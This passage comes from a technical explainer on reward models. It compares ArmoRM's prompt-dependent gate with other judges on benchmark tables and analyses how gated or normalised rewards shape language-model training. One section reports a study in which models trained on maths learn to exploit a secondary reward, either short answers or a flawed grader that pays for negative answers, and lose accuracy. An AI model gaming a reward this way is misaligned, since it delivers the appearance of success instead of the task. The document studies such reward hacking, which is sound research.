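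*Autorubric* (2026) reports a cheaper version, in which judging cost about $12 for a training run with 50 steps, 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt. That is 12,800 responses at roughly a tenth of a cent each, with seven or eight criteria to check per response. Writing weights is a separate cost that can grow quickly. Yang and colleagues' method compares every pair of criteria in both orders, so ten criteria need 90 queries, or 180 if the model repeats the comparisons. The method needs these queries only once per prompt, however many responses are judged.

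A gate gives the same prompt the same weights every time, apart from tiny numerical differences. DeepSeek-GRM can also be repeatable if it always picks the most likely next word. With random sampling, it averaged 67.9 on the four benchmarks from a single run and 71.0 when the scores from 32 runs were summed. The 3.1-point difference gives some idea of how much a judgement depends on which criteria and critique the model happens to write.

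### Accuracy on shared tests

Liu and colleagues list published results for ArmoRM beside their own. They also trained a single-score model on the same 27-billion-parameter base as their own model, using training data chosen to suit it.

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 64.6 | 69.2 |
| Single score, 27B | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
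| DeepSeek-GRM, one run, no random variation | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 runs and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With a single run, DeepSeek-GRM leads ArmoRM by only 0.7 points on average, despite its larger base model. The lead is bigger on PPE Preference, which uses human preference labels, but the single-score model beats even the version of DeepSeek-GRM that uses the most compute on that test. Written criteria therefore can't be the whole reason for the lead over ArmoRM there. DeepSeek-GRM also leads ArmoRM by 4.4 points on RMB, whose labels came from GPT-4o, but trails it by the same amount on RewardBench.

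Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on seven newer benchmarks, where it averaged 65.7%. The three specialised judges of similar size (7 billion parameters), which write critiques, averaged 57.6%, 59.0% and 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the last of these, its own model, but the seven results average 63.4%.) The 32-billion-parameter versions of the judges beat ArmoRM, with 70.1%, 70.4% and 73.0%. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with a single score and no gate also beat it, with 68.7%.

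ArmoRM did worst on WPB, a benchmark of writing that includes fiction, poetry and role-play. It ranked 45.0% of the pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, while the best 32-billion-parameter judge got 63.7%. None of ArmoRM's attributes covers originality or characterisation, so the gate has no score for either to weight. But the Skywork model, which isn't limited to named attributes, got only 53.2%, so the attribute list may be only part of the problem.

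## What changes when a language model is trained on a gated reward?

A reward model ranks two responses correctly if it scores the better one higher. When developers train a language model on the rewards, the size of the difference usually matters too, so a gate can affect how strongly the language model learns to prefer a response as well as which response it prefers. There appears to be no published comparison of language models trained with gated and fixed weights, so most of the evidence comes from theory and experiments on related rewards.

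### A separate exchange rate for each prompt

Suppose a change to a response lowers its corrected safety score by 0.1. With gate weights of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.7 on safety, helpfulness has to rise by 0.23 to keep the reward the same. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it only has to rise by 0.011. The gate sets this trade-off separately for each prompt, while fixed weights apply the same one to every prompt.

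Training normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which helps keep the text fluent. In the standard form given by Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, training maximises:

average of R(x, y) − τ × average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training answers prompt x with response y, and π_ref(y|x) is the starting model's probability. The strength of the penalty is τ, which has nothing to do with the quantile levels in QRM. At the optimum, R − τ log(π/π_ref) must be the same for every response to a prompt. Otherwise, moving some probability from a response with a low value to one with a high value would improve the total. Solving for π gives:

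π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x, y) / τ) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same amount to every reward on a prompt changes only Z, so the probabilities depend on differences between rewards. Training multiplies the odds of response A over response B by exp((R(A) − R(B)) / τ).

In the earlier two-attribute example, response A was safe and fairly helpful, while B was more helpful but much less safe. With gate weights of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, A's reward was 0.432 higher than B's. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and τ is 0.1, the optimal model gives A 75 times as often as B. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A's reward was 0.024 lower than B's, and the optimal model gives A only 44% of the time.

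### Some prompts get a stronger push

Gate weights sum to one, but the spread of the rewards depends on which attributes get the weight. Suppose that on each of two prompts, the better response leads by 0.30 on safety and 0.05 on coherence. On the first prompt, the gate gives safety 0.9 and coherence 0.1, so the reward gap is 0.275. On the second, it reverses the weights, so the gap is 0.075. With τ at 0.1, the odds of the better response rise by a factor of 15.6 on the first prompt and 2.1 on the second.

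A stronger push can be appropriate when the reward gap between two responses is larger, because under the Bradley-Terry loss a larger gap means a more confident prediction of which one is preferred. But a gap can also be large only because an attribute's ratings vary widely, as safety's 0-or-1 ratings tend to. Even with fixed weights, the push varies between prompts because the spread of the attribute scores does, and the gate adds to this variation by changing the weights too.

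The spread of rewards also affects how quickly the model learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal rewards to the responses a language model is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the average reward variance to the power of −1/3. If a gate reduced the standard deviation of rewards to a third on every prompt, the variance would fall to a ninth and the bound would roughly double.

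Preference accuracy doesn't measure how much rewards vary across a language model's responses. Razin and colleagues showed that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be far slower than training with a very inaccurate one. A gate could therefore rank more pairs correctly and still slow training by moving weight to attributes whose scores hardly vary.

The choice of τ also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a penalty that suits one reward model can be useless for another. In tests with *reward-lens*, average reward gaps were about 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for a single-score Skywork model. With τ at 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.6, while a gap of 7 multiplies them by about 10^30.

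### Ranking and normalising within a prompt

Matrenok and colleagues remove differences in spread by replacing each reward with a rank. Their method, QRPO, samples responses from the starting model and computes the share that score no higher than the response being trained on. This rank is called a quantile, but it differs from QRM's quantiles, which describe the spread of ratings for a single response.

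If the rewards are continuous and the ranks are exact, the starting model's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. Z is then τ × (exp(1/τ) − 1) on every prompt, and the optimum is always equally far from the starting model. In the example with gaps of 0.275 and 0.075, suppose the better response is at the 80th percentile and the worse one at the 30th on both prompts. With τ at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by exp(5), or about 148, on both prompts. The gate's exchange rate still matters because it determines the order of the responses.

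The disadvantage is that small errors can count as much as real differences, because the ranks run from 0 to 1 even when all the likely answers to a prompt are equally good. The ranks can also be rough, since Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 sampled responses per prompt.

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, normalises rewards instead. It generates a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, so doubling every reward on a prompt changes nothing. A variant called Dr.GRPO only subtracts the average, so prompts with more widely spread rewards keep their larger differences. Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch also preserves these differences.

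Even within-prompt normalisation doesn't make all prompts count equally. *MCPO* (2026) finds that when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, GRPO gives a prompt less weight as the model's success rate p rises above 50%. The average absolute value of a normalised reward is 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 1 at a success rate of 50% and 0.6 at 90%. Normalising gives the rewards the same standard deviation on every prompt, but the shape of their distribution can still differ. Exact ranking makes both the same across prompts.

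Developers can also normalise each attribute's scores before adding them up, as the MO-GRPO algorithm does. This changes how much a gain in one attribute counts against a loss in another. As with rescaled rubric criteria, it also magnifies errors in scores that hardly vary, such as safety scores on a maths problem.

### Why one global weight can fail

Normalising the total reward can also cancel the effect of a low weight. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied this with a primary reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity. Each is either 0 or 1. In their simplified model, a language model has three ways of answering a prompt:

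- One earns neither reward.
- The secondary-favouring answer always earns the secondary reward, and also earns the primary one with probability η.
- The primary-favouring answer earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability ρ and nothing with probability 1 − ρ.

The quantity η measures how compatible the two rewards are, and ρ measures how often an attempt at the primary task succeeds when it doesn't earn both. If η is 0, no answer earns both. The answer that favours the primary task then has an expected reward of ρ times the primary weight, and the answer that favours the secondary task has an expected reward equal to the secondary weight. Ordinary training on expected reward therefore favours the primary task only if the ratio of the secondary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. With a ratio of 0.5, training favours the primary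 task on a prompt where ρ is 0.9, but not on one where ρ is 0.3.

Even a ratio below the smallest ρ can fail with GRPO, which normalises rewards within each group. Suppose that in a group of eight responses, none earns the primary reward and two earn the secondary one, which has a weight of 0.1. The average is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so those two responses get a normalised reward of 1.73. They would still get 1.73 if the weight were 0.001. Groups like this are common when ρ is small.

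The table gives, for η = 0, the largest ratio of secondary to primary weight at which training still settled on the primary-favouring answer. In the first GRPO column, training starts from an 85% chance of the primary-favouring answer, and in the second, from a 60% chance of the secondary-favouring one.

| ρ | Training on expected reward | GRPO, start favours primary | GRPO, start favours secondary |
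|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any secondary weight below the primary weight worked, and 0 means that even a ratio of 0.001 failed. When ρ was 0.2 or less, even the start that favours the primary task failed at every ratio tested.

The GRPO thresholds come from numerical calculations, not a proof. The calculations assume a single prompt, groups of eight answers, no drift penalty, and average updates instead of randomly sampled ones. They also assume that each answer's probability can change independently, which isn't true of a real language model.

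Li and colleagues also trained language models on maths problems with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on a secondary reward. One secondary reward was for answers under 200 tokens. The other was for any negative final answer, to imitate a flaw in a grading program. The table shows the percentage of problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Model | Secondary reward | Correctness only | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
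|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Short answer | 48.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 48.1 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Short answer | 63.4 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 63.4 | 61.6 |

The same weights worked in only one of the four settings. Counting the secondary reward only for correct answers kept accuracy close to the correctness-only level in all four.

This is a reason not to use a single global weight, but only a partial reason to use a gate like ArmoRM's. A gate could lower the secondary weight on hard prompts, but ρ also depends on the language model's skill. That skill changes during training, while the gate's weights for a given prompt stay the same. Softmax weights are also never exactly zero, and GRPO can magnify the effect of a very small weight.

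ArmoRM's scores are continuous, so a group will rarely have only two reward levels, but a similar problem can arise. If eight responses have equal helpfulness scores and safety has a weight of 0.05, safety scores between 0.80 and 0.90 change the reward by at most 0.005. Normalising makes these differences as large as if safety had all the weight.

### Training on ArmoRM's scores and labels

Developers have used ArmoRM to label preference pairs for training. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a method that trains a language model directly on such pairs. Its original experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct used another reward model, PairRM, to rank the candidate responses. After the team switched to ArmoRM in July 2024, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.7% to 53.7%.

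The team also changed two of SimPO's settings, so we can't credit the whole 9-point gain to the labels. But the paper reports results with both labellers for nine training methods, and all nine scored higher with ArmoRM, by 1.0 to 11.2 points, so better labels are probably the main reason for the gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because it replaces one entire reward model with another.

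The team later trained Gemma-2-9B-it on ArmoRM labels, and the model's adjusted win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%. It also rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. These votes are useful evidence from people, but there was no version trained with another labeller for comparison.

The Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 68.7% to 55.7% after SimPO training with ArmoRM's labels, and to 50.7% with PairRM's. The learning rate seems to be a major cause. In a separate test, lowering it almost eliminated the loss in maths but also cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 38.8%.

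When ArmoRM only labels pairs, the labels leave out the size of the reward gap, so the gate affects training only where it changes which response is chosen or rejected. Developers could isolate the gate's effect by labelling the same responses twice, once with the gate and once with fixed weights on the same attribute scores, and then training an otherwise identical model on each set of labels.

Matrenok and colleagues compared four training methods that use ArmoRM. DPO and SimPO use its labels, REBEL uses raw reward differences, and QRPO uses ranks. The table shows adjusted win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.

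| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |

QRPO beat REBEL in every row, by 3.7 to 10.3 points. This fits the idea that removing differences in spread helps, but the gap could also arise because REBEL learns from pairs of responses and QRPO from single responses. All four methods used the gated model, so the table doesn't measure the gate's effect.

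In the same experiments, the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air with DPO and SimPO showed a clear bias towards longer answers, while those trained with REBEL and QRPO showed much less. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting ArmoRM's scores to labels discards some of the information that corrects for verbosity.

The closest experiments vary the weights during training. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights on goals such as accuracy and conciseness, and reports better trade-offs than several fixed settings. The weight on accuracy kept growing, apparently because accuracy was harder to learn. *SAW* (2026) also changes weights by training stage. For a small model learning to use software tools, it sped up early progress, but the final rewards were about the same as without it. The gains were larger for summarising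 Reddit posts. Neither method appears to set different weights for different prompts, so these results are little evidence of how a gate would affect training.

### Risk-averse training with quantiles

Dorka used QRM's predicted quantiles to train a language model to avoid very poor responses. The reward for each response was the average, over its predicted quantiles r, of:

−exp(−a × r)

The number a controls how heavily low quantiles count. In the earlier QRM example, response A had combined quantiles of 0.62, 0.72 and 0.82, and response B had 0.44, 0.78 and 0.94. Both averaged 0.72. When a is 5, A's reward is −0.030 and B's is −0.047, so training favours A, the less risky response.

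This formula also strengthens the training signal on prompts where all rewards are low. If every quantile on a prompt is 0.3 lower, the reward differences between responses become exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times larger. Normalising within the prompt would remove this effect.

Dorka trained Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, then trained two versions with reinforcement learning, one on the risk-averse reward and the other on the plain average of the quantiles. The risk-averse version ended with higher predicted quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25, while the average reward was similar for both.

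Dorka shows these results only in a graph, and the scores come from the same QRM that supplied the training rewards. The risk-averse model may have learned to produce text that QRM predicts is unlikely to get low ratings, without reducing the number of responses people would dislike. This could be checked with an independent judge or human ratings. Both versions used the same gate, so the experiment tests the risk-averse formula, not the prompt-dependent weights.
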